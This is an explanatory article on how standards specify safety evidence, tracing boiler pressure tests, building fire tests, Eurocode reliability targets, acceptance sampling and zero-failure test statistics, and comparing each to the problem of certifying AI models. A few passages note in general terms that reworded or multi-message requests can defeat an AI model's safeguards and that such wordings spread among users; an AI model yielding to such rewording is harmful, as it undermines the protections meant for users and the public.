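# Standards and codes that specify the evidence required for AI safety

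## What does it mean for a standard to specify evidence?

An evidence requirement is the part of a technical standard that states what a maker must show, by what method, with what result and to whom, before others accept a product as safe. Engineers and governments have written such requirements for boilers, buildings, medicines and aircraft, in some cases for more than a century. They are now writing them for artificial intelligence (AI), where people agree much less about what would count as proof. Most parts of an AI evidence requirement come from the older fields, and the pressure test of a steam boiler includes nearly all of them.

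### The pressure test of a steam boiler

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, bringing part of the building down on the people working there and starting a fire. Fifty-eight people died and 117 others were injured, according to The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), which the boiler's insurer published the next month. The boiler had a clean record. In October 1891 it passed an inspection in the maker's shop and a water-pressure test at 150 pounds per square inch. An inspector examined it again on 28 December 1904 and found no defects, and the factory seems not to have fired it again until the day before the explosion.

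The insurer blamed a crack hidden in a lap joint, a seam where one plate overlaps another. Such a crack starts on the face where the plates touch and can run deep along the joint before it breaks through anywhere. Until then it is invisible and doesn't leak. The insurer had an interest in this finding, since its inspector had approved the boiler, but five boiler experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed that no known test would find such a crack. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, in an article for the centenary in 2005, wrote instead that the old boiler overheated. The boiler's safety plug, made of soft metal that melts when the water drops too far, was found intact in the wreck, which is evidence against low water, the usual cause of overheating.

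Massachusetts responded with a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a boiler code and published the code in 1915 as the 1914 edition, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprinted that code with the state's own draft rules, so readers can compare the two.

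The test takes up two short paragraphs. A finished boiler must undergo a water test at one and a half times its maximum allowable working pressure. The tester must keep the pressure from exceeding the required figure by more than 6 per cent, and must remove the safety valves or clamp them shut so that they do not open early. Water suits the test because it hardly compresses, so a shell that fails leaks or tears without the violent release that steam would cause.

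The working pressure comes from a calculation. For boilers already in use, the code gives it as

P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

where TS is the tensile strength of the plate, t its thickness, E the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the strength of solid plate, R the inside radius and FS the factor of safety, the margin between the computed bursting pressure and the pressure allowed. Take a boiler of the Brockton size, 72 inches across with plates three-eighths of an inch thick. Assume steel of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint three-quarters as strong as the plate, and a factor of safety of 5. The formula allows about 86 pounds per square inch, and the test pressure is then about 129.

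The test proves little by itself. With a factor of safety of 5, testing at one and a half times the working pressure loads the joint to only 30 per cent of its computed breaking load, so a joint that had lost two-thirds of its strength could in principle still hold. The margin of five depends on the calculation and the quality of the steel, while the test mostly catches gross errors of material and workmanship.

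The 1914 paragraphs also do not state what counts as a pass or who must watch the test, although another part of the code did require shop inspection of power boilers. Later editions filled in some of this. In the version that the Wisconsin Legislature publishes, the tester gradually raises the pressure to at least one and a half times the working limit, may then lower it to that limit, and holds it steady while someone examines the boiler closely. The metal must be no hotter than 120 degrees Fahrenheit during the examination. The maker signs a data report and a qualified inspector countersigns it. The paragraphs on the test still give no figure for leakage, and the result depends on the examiner's visual judgment.

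### The parts of an evidence requirement

The boiler test breaks down into eight parts, and they apply to any evidence requirement, whatever the product.

| Part | What it settles | In the boiler test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the evidence is meant to show, and about what | This boiler, as built, can hold its stated working pressure |
| Kind of evidence | Calculation, test, inspection, record of use or argument | A physical test, alongside a strength calculation |
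| Method | How to do it, so that someone else could repeat it | Fill with water, disable the safety valves, raise the pressure under control |
| Amount | How many items, how often, how severe | Every finished boiler, once, at 1.5 times working pressure |
| Acceptance criterion | The result that counts as a pass, fixed beforehand | Implied: the boiler holds and does not leak |
| Producer | Who generates the evidence | The maker |
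| Judge | Who decides whether it is good enough | A qualified inspector, under the later text |
| Lapse | When the evidence stops counting | After a year, for California's inspection certificate |

The claim is the easiest part to neglect when writing a standard, because it looks obvious. In the Brockton case, the 1891 test supported a claim about a new boiler in a shop in Cambridgeport. By 1905 the factory needed evidence for a different claim, that a boiler nearly fourteen years old was still sound, but the evidence was an inspection that could not reveal the defect that mattered.

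The judge must be both competent and independent, and a standard can secure one without the other. Under California's draft, inspectors had to pass a state examination and could do no other work, but they could be employed by the insurer or even by the company that ran the boiler. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires two inspectors for ships' boilers. An inspector with a National Board commission carries out the ASME code's inspections, and a marine inspector checks the boiler after installation.

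A standard can give evidence less weight as it ages instead of having it expire all at once. California's draft required a yearly inspection, and a certificate in the boiler room showed the pressure allowed for the coming year. For lap-jointed boilers more than about twenty years old, the draft also generally raised the factor of safety by 0.5 for every further five years. Raising it from 5 to 5.5 lowers the allowed pressure by about 9 per cent.

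### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A *standard* is a published document, usually written by a committee, that sets requirements or methods. It is voluntary unless something else makes it binding. A *code* is a collected set of rules for one field, written so that a government can adopt it as law. A *regulation* is binding from the start because a public authority issues it under statutory powers. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure a maker or outside body uses to check that a product meets the standard. For boilers, it ends with a signed data report and a stamp on the metal.

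In its covering letter, the ASME committee said its primary object was safe boilers, but acknowledged that it had also tried to avoid hardship to makers and users by not departing too far from existing practice. ASME is a private society, and a code from such a body has legal force only when a legislature or agency gives it that force. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2*, the statute on the duties of the state's boiler board, lets the board write its own rules or adopt those of a recognized engineering organization. The rules have the force of law once the state secretary has them on file. California's draft adopted the 1914 edition by name, with changes to a few paragraphs.

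Under its Boiler Safety Act of 2005, which the National Board printed in full, South Carolina instead accepts conformity with the most recent edition of the ASME code as conformity with accepted engineering standards. The presumption of conformity in European Union law works similarly. An owner with a boiler of special design can still get a permit by showing, on a preponderance of the evidence, that it is equally safe. Because the act refers to the most recent edition, a private committee can change what satisfies the law without a new vote. A reference to a fixed edition keeps that power with the state, but the rule can become outdated.

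Adoption can be quick or very slow. Wisconsin brought its boiler rules closer to ASME's in November 1915, the same year ASME published its code, according to the Industrial Commission of Wisconsin's *Boiler and Unfired Pressure Vessel Code* (1957). South Carolina needed twenty bills over thirty years to pass its act. According to ASME's history of the code, 49 of the 50 states have adopted parts of it by law, but that count probably predates South Carolina's act.

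Insurance can enforce a standard much as legislation can, because boiler owners who want cover have to meet the standard whether or not the law requires it. California's draft excused a boiler from state inspection if an insurer inspected it, the insurer's rules matched the state's, and its inspectors held state certificates. The draft also required insurers to report every boiler on which they refused or cancelled cover, and to give the reason. In South Carolina, owners file an insurance certificate as proof that their boiler passed inspection.

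A contract makes a standard binding more simply. A buyer writes the standard into the order, and a maker who departs from it is in breach. Liability is less predictable. Under the modern boiler code, the responsibilities assigned to each party concern compliance with the code and create no contractual relations or legal liabilities. A court hearing a negligence claim may still treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful maker would have done, although compliance rarely settles the case. At Brockton, the district attorney found nobody criminally responsible, because the boiler had passed the checks that inspectors knew how to make. He laid the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler.

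### Prescriptive, performance and process rules

The evidence a maker must provide depends on how the rule is written. A *prescriptive rule* fixes the design or the material. For example, the 1914 code allowed lengthwise lap joints in steam-heating boilers only up to a pressure of 15 pounds per square inch and a diameter of 60 inches. An inspector can check compliance with little more than a tape measure and the rated pressure. Such a rule makes sense where no test can find the defect, as with the hidden crack. But compliance shows only that the boiler has a permitted joint. Whether a boiler with that joint is safe depends on whether the committee was right about what makes boilers fail, and a maker with a better idea has no way to show it under the rule itself.

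A *performance rule* specifies the result but not the design. Under the same code, a boiler's safety valves must discharge all the steam it can generate without letting the pressure rise more than 6 per cent above the maximum. The code offers three ways to check this. The most direct is to shut every other outlet and force the fires as hard as possible. The other two are to calculate how much steam the boiler can make, from either the fuel it burns or the water it takes in, and compare that with the valves' rated capacity. None of the three shows whether a valve that works today will still work after a year of scale and neglect, and the indirect checks also depend on the rated capacities being right.

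Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, thinks performance rules have a better reputation than the evidence supports. He describes the reasons for using them as largely theoretical and conjectural, with little empirical research on how they work in practice. He wants regulators to compare them with the alternatives case by case, with attention to enforcement and unintended consequences, rather than abandon them. The boiler valves suggest why enforcement matters. A performance rule is only as good as its test, and someone has to design that test, pay for it and notice when it no longer resembles actual use.

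A *process rule* fixes the steps that an organisation must take and record, but leaves the result open. For example, a food-safety rule might require a processor to work out where its product could become contaminated, set controls at those points and keep records of them. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied such rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and found that the rules could be effective under some conditions. In an earlier paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) describe these rules as shifting discretion from the government to the firm, which is attractive when the firm understands its own hazards better than any regulator could. They identify two drawbacks: regulators must step in at several stages of production, and nobody is quite sure what counts as good management.

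Complete records show that a firm followed the steps in a process rule, and perhaps that it did so with care, but they do not prove that the steps achieved the intended outcome. The December 1904 inspection was properly carried out, as far as anyone could tell, but the boiler exploded within hours of going back into regular use.

### Why AI is a hard case

The boiler code has a provision for parts whose strength nobody can calculate. The maker builds a full-sized sample and tests it under pressure to find out how much it can bear. Almost every part of an AI system presents the same problem. Developers of a modern AI model set up a network with a very large number of adjustable values, and a training process tunes those values on data until the network produces the desired outputs, so nobody designs the model's behaviour line by line. Engineers cannot yet predict that behaviour from the finished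 values, as they can compute a boiler's bursting pressure from the thickness of its plate. Tests therefore have to provide evidence that calculation provides for a boiler.

Tests of an AI model also support narrower conclusions than tests of a boiler. A sound boiler that holds 129 pounds per square inch will hold 86 on the same day, so one severe test covers every milder one. Testers can't rank requests to an AI model this way, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone rewords it or spreads it over several messages, and nobody knows in advance which wording is the most severe test. AI models are easier to test in one respect, because copies of a model can be identical, while boilers of the same design can differ if one is made from a bad batch of steel.

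A standard also needs to define the claim that the evidence should support. A boiler has one job and a stamped working pressure. People use the same general-purpose model to write letters, run software and answer medical questions, and many of those uses did not exist when the developer tested it. A claim that the model is safe, without specifying a use, has no equivalent of a working pressure, so it is hard to see what result would count as a pass. A claim about one use is easier to test, but it no longer applies when someone uses the model for something else.

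It is also difficult to decide when a certificate should lapse. Developers revise or replace their models within months, and the firms that build products on them change the instructions, data and connected tools in between. A certificate valid for a year could easily outlast the system it describes. A shorter one leaves less time to gather useful evidence, and someone must still decide how large a change invalidates the old results.

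## How do building codes decide what proof is enough?

Building codes face a problem similar to the one AI poses. Most buildings are one of a kind, and nobody can test a finished house by loading it until it falls down. Codes therefore accept four kinds of proof. A builder can follow a table of permitted designs, put a sample of a wall or floor through a standard test, calculate that the structure is strong enough, or persuade an official that something new is as good as what the code already permits. A single building usually relies on several of these. For example, the stairs may follow a table, the walls may match a sample that passed a fire test, and calculations may show that the frame is strong enough.

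### Following a table

The International Building Code is a model code that a private association publishes and that American states and cities adopt, usually with changes. One of its tables covers blocks of flats with a single exit. In the version in the International Code Council's *2024 International Building Code Errata* (2024), a storey with one exit can have no more than four flats, and the walk to the exit can be no longer than 125 feet. The table permits a single exit only up to the third storey. Footnotes also require sprinklers throughout the building and openings for emergency escape and rescue.

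This is a prescriptive rule, like the boiler code's limits on lap joints. An official can check it by counting front doors on a drawing and measuring a distance. The table does not give the committee's reasons, so a reader cannot tell whether the limit of four flats came from experiments, past fires or negotiation between members.

### Testing in a furnace

Codes often require a wall or floor to resist fire for an hour or two. The usual American method for testing whether it does is ASTM E119, now in its 2026 edition, *Standard Test Methods for Fire Tests of Building Construction and Materials* (ASTM International, 2026). The method dates to 1917, according to an earlier edition (ASTM International, 2012).

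The laboratory builds a specimen of the wall, floor or column, puts weight on it if it would carry weight in use, and exposes it to a furnace. The operator controls the burners so that the temperature follows a fixed curve: about 1,000°F (538°C) after five minutes, 1,700°F (927°C) after an hour and 2,000°F (1,093°C) after four hours. The international standard ISO 834 has a similar curve, which it defines by a formula:

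T = 20 + 345 × log₁₀(8t + 1)

where T is the furnace temperature in degrees Celsius and t is the time in minutes. This gives 576°C after five minutes and 945°C after an hour.

A specimen's fire rating is the time until its first failure, normally rounded down to a step such as 60 or 120 minutes. *ASTM E119*, an account of the test method by the testing company Intertek, lists the main kinds of failure: the temperature rises too much, flames or hot gases come through, or the specimen can no longer hold up its load. For a wall, the usual temperature limit is an average rise of 250°F (139°C) on the side away from the fire, which is meant to keep things in the next room from catching fire. Most walls must also withstand a jet from a fire hose, which the laboratory may test on a second specimen.

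This test's evidence requirements are much more complete than those of the 1914 boiler test. The method is repeatable, and the laboratory knows what will count as a failure before it lights the burners. The weak point is the limited claim that the test supports. ASTM's own long list of what the test leaves out includes smoke and toxic gas, the joints between walls and floors, sockets and pipes that pass through the wall (unless the laboratory built them into the specimen), and lengths or components other than those tested. The test also leaves out flame spreading over a surface, which is how fire climbed the outside of Grenfell Tower in London in 2017.

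Real fires also differ from the curve. A room's temperature depends on its contents, its size and how much air reaches the fire. ASTM International therefore describes the ratings as comparative and warns against treating them as proof of suitability under other conditions. A one-hour wall might last forty minutes in a severe fire and two hours in a mild one. The rating supports the narrower claim that the wall outlasted a half-hour wall under the same exposure. The test also cannot show whether an hour is long enough for a given building. A committee decides that and lists the required ratings in another table.

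### Calculating to a target

European codes let engineers show by calculation that a building's frame is strong enough. The basic rules are in EN 1990, the first of the Eurocodes, which BSI, Britain's standards body, published as *Eurocode* (2002). A beam's strength, R, and the effect of the load on it, E, are both uncertain. The beam survives as long as g = R − E stays above zero. The *reliability index*, β, is the average of g divided by its standard deviation, so it measures how many standard deviations lie between the expected result and failure.

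Suppose the strength averages 150 units with a standard deviation of 15, and the load effect averages 90 with a standard deviation of 5. The average margin is 60. If strength and load vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is the square root of 15² + 5², or 15.8. The index is 60 / 15.8 = 3.8. If both quantities are also normally distributed, the chance of a margin at or below zero is about 7 in 100,000.

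That is the usual target for an ordinary building over 50 years. An annex to EN 1990 recommends different minimums according to how much harm a failure would do:

| Consequences of failure | Example | Minimum index over 50 years | Matching chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouse, storage barn | 3.3 | About 48 in 100,000 |
| Medium | Flats, offices | 3.8 | About 7 in 100,000 |
| High | Grandstand, concert hall | 4.3 | About 1 in 100,000 |

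Few engineers ever do this calculation. They use *partial factors*, which are fixed numbers that reduce the strength and increase the load before the engineer compares the two. The annexes explain how to derive such factors from the target. The strength to use in design is the average minus 0.8 × β standard deviations, and the load to use is the average plus 0.7 × β standard deviations. In the example, the design strength is 150 − (0.8 × 3.8 × 15) = 104.4 and the design load is 90 + (0.7 × 3.8 × 5) = 103.3. The strength is the larger, so the beam passes, though only just. (The weights 0.8 and 0.7 are approximations. With these figures they are slightly lenient, and would pass a beam with a true index of about 3.7.)

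The last step is to turn these results into factors that an engineer can apply to values they can look up. Codes usually list the strength of a material as the value that only 5 per cent of samples fall below, which here is 125.3. Dividing that by the design strength of 104.4 gives a factor of 1.2. For a steady load such as the building's own weight, the listed value is normally close to the average, which here is 90. Dividing the design load of 103.3 by that gives a factor of about 1.15. Because the two factors already account for the probability theory, an engineer only has to divide 125.3 by 1.2, multiply 90 by 1.15, and check that the first result is larger.

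The Eurocodes' actual factors are larger on the load side. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for wind, snow and the weight of people and furniture. On the strength side, concrete has a factor of 1.5 and reinforcing bars 1.15, partly because concrete varies more from batch to batch. Structural steel has a factor of 1.0, and its margin is instead in the listed strength, which is so low that only about one piece in 10,000 would fall below it.

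Better evidence can justify a lower safety factor. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) proposes a way to calculate how much a material's factor should fall when quality control makes the material less variable. EN 1990 already permits a lower material factor where inspection is stricter than the building's class requires. A builder can therefore achieve the required safety with either more concrete or more checking.

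Engineers can also derive a part's strength from their own tests, following rules in an annex to BSI's text of EN 1990. The engineer and the laboratory should agree on a plan before testing, including a prediction of the results and of how the part will fail. If the results differ significantly from the prediction, someone should look for an explanation, which may mean more tests or a different model. The annex also states that one test, or very few, cannot support ordinary statistical conclusions without extensive prior knowledge.

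### How much the target means

EN 1990 describes its failure probability of 7 in 100,000 as "notional", a working value for setting factors and comparing structures, and expressly says it is not a forecast of how many buildings will fall down. Actual failures depend heavily on human error, which the calculation omits. The annexes deal with error mainly by specifying who checks the design. The designer alone can check the design of a greenhouse, but a colleague should check that of an office, and a different organisation should check that of a grandstand.

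According to the same annexes, committees chose most of the factors by calibrating to a long tradition of building rather than deriving them from the target, so that new designs would be about as strong as old ones that had stood up. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) dates the first research on formal targets to the 1970s and finds no such targets in earlier codes, so for most of their history codes specified proof without stating how safe the result had to be.

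Experts still disagree about the right target. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of researchers, sets targets by weighing the harm from a failure against the cost of preventing it. Its *Target Reliability* gives a one-year value of 4.2 for the most common case, while EN 1990 gives 4.7 for an ordinary building over the same period. Failure is roughly ten times as likely at 4.2 as at 4.7. The committee also recommends a lower target where uncertainty is very large, as with earthquakes, because reaching a high one would cost too much.

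The factors also come closer to the target in some cases than in others. Köhler and colleagues calculated the index for 810 combinations of material, load and type of failure, using the standard factors and each of the three load-combination formulas that countries can choose from. The formula that came closest to the target of 3.8 gave a weighted average of 3.74, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. On this calculation, the worst case is more than two thousand times as likely to fail as the best. Separate factors for wind, snow and other loads would roughly halve the spread and raise the factor for snow from 1.5 to 2.35.

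Differences between countries widen the range further. Markova, Sousa and colleagues, in *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, compared the values 20 European countries chose for the parameters that the Eurocodes let each country set. The reliability index ran from 2.9 for one type of floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in Britain. Markova and colleagues still judged the general level of safety good, partly because a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one part of it.

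Köhler and colleagues see the unevenness mainly as a waste of material. They know of no evidence that the formulas with lower averages have led to more failures in about twenty years of use. That is reassuring, but collapses are so rare that a real difference could take a very long time to show up. The revised EN 1990 keeps partial factors as the "default method", according to *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025), a workshop presentation from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

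### Proving equivalence

To avoid shutting out new materials, the International Building Code lets builders use materials, designs and construction methods that it does not describe, provided that it does not specifically prohibit them and the building official approves them. This clause is section 104.2.3 in the 2024 edition and was 104.11 before that. The 2015 wording, reproduced in SBCA's *Alternative materials and Research reports*, requires the official to find that the proposal is satisfactory, complies with the intent of the code and is "not less than the equivalent" of what the code prescribes in quality, strength, effectiveness, fire resistance, durability and safety.

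The official is usually a city or county employee with wide discretion over the evidence. Where a recognized test standard exists, the builder should use it. Where none exists, the official approves the test procedure and decides who is fit to carry it out, according to WABO's *2024 IBC Update*, training slides from Washington State's association of building officials. The official can also require the owner to supply a technical opinion and report. So one person may decide the method, who produces the evidence, and the acceptance criterion, and then judge the result. Small towns probably lack the fire engineers that a large city may have on staff, and two towns could reach opposite decisions about the same wall panel.

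Product evaluation reports are the usual way to avoid having each building official review the same evidence. A definition in a proposal from the International Code Council (2022) includes product evaluation among the services that an agency can provide once the building official has approved the agency. The best-known agency in the United States is the council's own subsidiary, ICC Evaluation Service. A manufacturer submits its test results to the agency, which checks them against criteria for that type of product. The agency then publishes a report stating which uses the evidence supports and under what conditions. Officials elsewhere can rely on that report.

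No official has to accept such a report, so each approval is legally separate, but in practice the report works as a precedent. An official who rejects a product that many others have accepted will have to explain why, and a competitor can read the criteria to learn which tests to run. If the product does well for some years, the committee may write it into the code, and the next builder can follow a table. But a mistake in one report can spread to every town that relies on it, and the manufacturer seeking approval pays for the evaluation.

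A report on a good sample also proves little about what the factory makes two years later. *Listing* partly solves this problem. Under the code's definition, as quoted in a course for architects from the trade publisher BNP Media, a listed product must appear on the list of an organisation that periodically inspects production.

Equivalence has a large advantage over calculation because nobody has to say how safe is safe enough. The new wall only has to match the old one. But this works only if the old wall was good enough, and the official has no duty to check that.

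### What buildings offer a code-writer and AI does not

All four routes depend on knowledge that committees already had. They knew roughly what loads a building would face, materials changed little for decades, and earlier buildings had shown which designs failed. Committees writing AI standards have much less of each kind of knowledge, though how much less varies.

The biggest difference between buildings and AI models is probably in the loads. Engineers can estimate the worst snowfall in fifty years from weather records. Past requests to an AI model are a poor guide to the worst ones to come, because some users look for its weak points, and once one of them finds a wording that defeats its safeguards, others can copy it. Calculating the reliability index also requires strength and load in the same units, so that one can be subtracted from the other. Nobody has a unit for how strongly a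 request pushes a model towards harmful behaviour, or for how much of that pressure the model can withstand.

The comparison of materials is less one-sided. Taras (2021) counts about 70 years of experience with standard grades of steel, at essentially the same notional level of safety. EN 1990 permits its statistical methods only when the data come from an identified and fairly uniform population and there are enough observations. One version of an AI model can supply enough observations, since a laboratory can test it thousands of times for less than it costs to fire-test one wall. But the next version is in effect a new material with no record of its own. The requests a model receives also do not come from an identified population, because its range of uses is so open-ended.

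The record of failures matters most for the Eurocodes' factors, because most of them come from tradition. But that record provides less evidence than it seems to. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points to a lack of feedback about how structures perform, and notes that engineers rarely know the real stresses in them. A building with twice the necessary strength looks the same as one that is barely adequate until an event like the 1994 Northridge earthquake reveals the difference. Still, a collapse is hard to miss, and investigators can examine the wreckage. When an AI system gives harmful advice, the user may be the only person who sees it, and the developer may hold the only record.

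Human error also makes risk harder to calculate. Structural engineers can leave it out of the index because they control it in other ways, such as independent checks of the drawings. With AI, much of the risk comes from developers' mistakes and users' deliberate misuse, so an index that excluded them would leave out much of what people want to know. A target of 3.8 for an AI model would look precise but have no basis without measured loads or a tradition to calibrate it against.

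The furnace test is easier to copy for AI. A standards body could fix a set of tests, define failure in advance, rank models by their results and publish what the tests leave out. Equivalence could work where an AI system takes over a job whose safety people have already measured, such as driving. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no prescribed design to match. A committee could write a table of permitted designs only if it already knew which designs were safe.

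The targets in the JCSS table apply only to structures for which construction and failure together would cost up to about ten times as much as construction alone. For much worse failures, the committee recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and accepts that the answer may be not to build the structure.

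## How does quality control turn a sample into a decision?

A fire laboratory usually burns one or two specimens of a wall, which is too few for ordinary statistics. A factory makes thousands of copies of the same product, so it can test a larger sample. Engineers use quality control methods to decide from that sample whether to keep the production line running and whether to ship what it has made. With these methods, they can calculate how many tests they need and how often their decision will be wrong. But the methods depend on conditions that tests of AI models often don't meet.

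### When to stop the line

Walter Shewhart, who worked for the Bell telephone system, devised the control chart in the 1920s. Suppose a machine fills bottles with an average of 500 millilitres and a standard deviation of 2 millilitres. Every half hour a worker measures four bottles and plots their average on a chart. These averages vary less than single bottles do, with a standard deviation of 2 divided by the square root of 4, which is 1 millilitre. Shewhart's limits lie three of these standard deviations (three "sigma") on either side of the long-run average, here at 497 and 503 millilitres.

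As long as the plotted averages stay inside the limits, the worker leaves the machine alone. A point outside the limits signals a problem such as a worn valve, which SAS's statistics software manual, *The SHEWHART Procedure*, calls a special cause. Someone then has to find and remove the cause.

The limits are a compromise between raising false alarms and missing real changes. If the averages are normally distributed, about 27 in 10,000 fall outside the limits by chance. With 48 samples a day, that is one false alarm roughly every eight days. Limits at two sigma would produce one every eleven hours, and workers would soon ignore the alarms. But wide limits are slow to reveal a small change. If the average drifts up by 1 millilitre and stays there, the chart will take about 22 hours to show it. Many factories therefore also test for patterns, such as seven points in a row that each rise above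 the last, though these tests cause more false alarms.

A process must be stable before anyone can make a claim about its output, because an unstable process has no single defect rate. If a valve is wearing out, a sample from Monday is weak evidence about Friday's bottles. The final draft of *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), accordingly defines a process average only for a period when the process is in statistical control.

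A stable process can still be a bad one. A machine that steadily puts 490 millilitres in a 500-millilitre bottle will stay within the limits on its control chart, because those limits are calculated from the machine's own past output. Deciding whether that output is good enough requires a separate acceptance criterion, set from outside the process.

### When to accept a lot

Buyers seldom see the maker's charts, but they must still accept or reject each *lot*, a quantity of items made under essentially the same conditions. In 1929, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories published a method for making this decision from a sample, and the American military adopted the approach in the Second World War to test bullets. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, by the US government's measurement institute, NIST, explains that the military couldn't test every bullet because none would be left to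 fire, but that skipping tests altogether could lead to disaster in battle. NIST adds that the purpose of acceptance sampling is to decide whether to accept the lot, not to estimate its quality.

The wartime plans grew into a military standard, MIL-STD-105, with Dodge among the main contributors, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982). Its last full edition was the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The department cancelled the standard with *MIL-STD-105E (NOTICE 1)* (1995), which pointed buyers to a civilian equivalent. The international descendant is ISO 2859-1. ISO's catalogue dates the third edition to January 2026, but Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), a column from April, still described it as awaiting publication because ISO's editors had introduced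 errors.

A plan of this kind needs only two numbers. Take one that requires an inspector to draw 125 items at random and accept the lot if 3 or fewer are defective. If a share p of a large lot is defective, the chance of finding exactly k defective items among the 125 is

C(125, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(125, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 125. Adding the results for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives the chance that the lot passes. For a lot with 1 per cent defective, the four terms are 0.285, 0.359, 0.225 and 0.093, which add up to 0.96.

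| Share of the lot that is defective | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 76% |
| 3% | 48% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 8% | 0.8% |

(The military standard uses a simpler approximation for samples above 80, which gives 13 per cent for a lot with 5 per cent defective.)

The table shows both ways the decision can go wrong. The *producer's risk* is the chance that the buyer rejects a lot whose quality the plan counts as acceptable. If that quality is 1 per cent defective, this plan's risk is about 4 per cent. The *consumer's risk* is the chance that the buyer accepts a lot of a specified bad quality. By custom, standards set this risk at 10 per cent, which for this plan corresponds to a quality of about 5.3 per cent defective.

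With a fixed sample size, reducing the risk of accepting a bad lot increases the risk of rejecting a good one. If the inspector allowed only 1 defective item in a sample of 125, a lot with 5 per cent defective would pass about 1 time in 80, but the buyer would also reject more than a third of the lots with 1 per cent defective. Only a larger sample reduces both risks, and it costs more to inspect. The size of the lot matters little if it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 125 gives nearly as much information about a lot of 50,000 as about one of 5,000.

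Sampling standards index their plans by an *acceptance quality limit*, the worst average quality that the buyer will tolerate over a series of lots. The Department of Defense states that choosing a limit gives the contractor no right to supply any defective unit, though people have misread the term as a permitted number of bad items.

### Tightening inspection after bad lots

A single sampling plan does little to stop a mediocre supplier. A factory whose output is always 3 per cent defective would have about half its lots accepted. ASTM's *preservation of the military standards for acceptance sampling* therefore calls the rules for switching between plans an essential feature of the military system.

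Under the 1989 rules, inspection starts at a normal level. After two rejections within five consecutive lots, the inspector moves to a tightened plan, and returns to the normal one only after accepting five lots in a row. If rejections under the tightened plan reach five in total, sampling stops and can't resume until the supplier has corrected the cause.

Suppose the tightened plan allows 2 defective items in 125 instead of 3. The factory with 3 per cent defective items would reach tightened inspection within a few lots. Only 27 per cent of its lots would then pass, so the fifth rejection would come, on average, after about seven more lots. The series of decisions therefore identifies a supplier that any single decision would probably have missed.

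After a supplier has had ten lots accepted with few defects and steady production, the inspector may use smaller samples. The new edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), also lets the buyer accept some lots without inspecting them. In the final draft, two lots in five, chosen at random, are still inspected. According to the draft, the scheme works by putting economic and psychological pressure on the producer. Rejected lots cost money, and the cheapest way to avoid them is to keep the defect rate below the limit.

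These methods suit defects that are fairly common. The 1989 standard states that its plans stop at an acceptance quality limit of 0.01 per cent, or one item in 10,000, and do not suit products with defect rates of a few per million. For rarer failures, a tester usually expects to see none and has to judge how much a test with no failures proves.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each trial of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a system failing at that rate would get through them no more than 5 per cent of the time:

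(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. For a limit of 1 per cent, the exact answer is 299 trials. For one in a thousand it is about 3,000, and for one in a million about 3 million.

The 95 per cent describes the test. The chance that a system which passed is good also depends on what share of the systems tested are good, so it need not be 95 per cent. If most systems tested are bad, many of those that pass will be bad too.

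The rule can reject a producer's system even when its failure rate is well below the limit. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the limit, would still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of no failures, it would need a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the limit. A standard can reduce this risk by allowing one failure in a longer test, which takes 473 trials for a limit of 1 per cent, but it must specify this before testing begins. A developer who keeps fixing failures and repeating the 299 trials until a set has none has not met the condition, because the chance of passing by luck grows with every attempt.

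### Miles and flight hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applied the rule to self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

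That is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. If the death rate were about the same as for human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. A safer car would need a longer test because it would produce fewer deaths to count. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release, and that some uncertainty will remain even with other methods.

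The distance required depends heavily on what counts as a failure and on the confidence level required. If a failure is a reported injury, which is about seventy times as common as a death, 4 million miles without one would be enough. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. A fleet of several thousand cars could cover the full distance in months, but it would already be in public use, so this would not be a trial before release. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, or the early miles would not be evidence about the final version.

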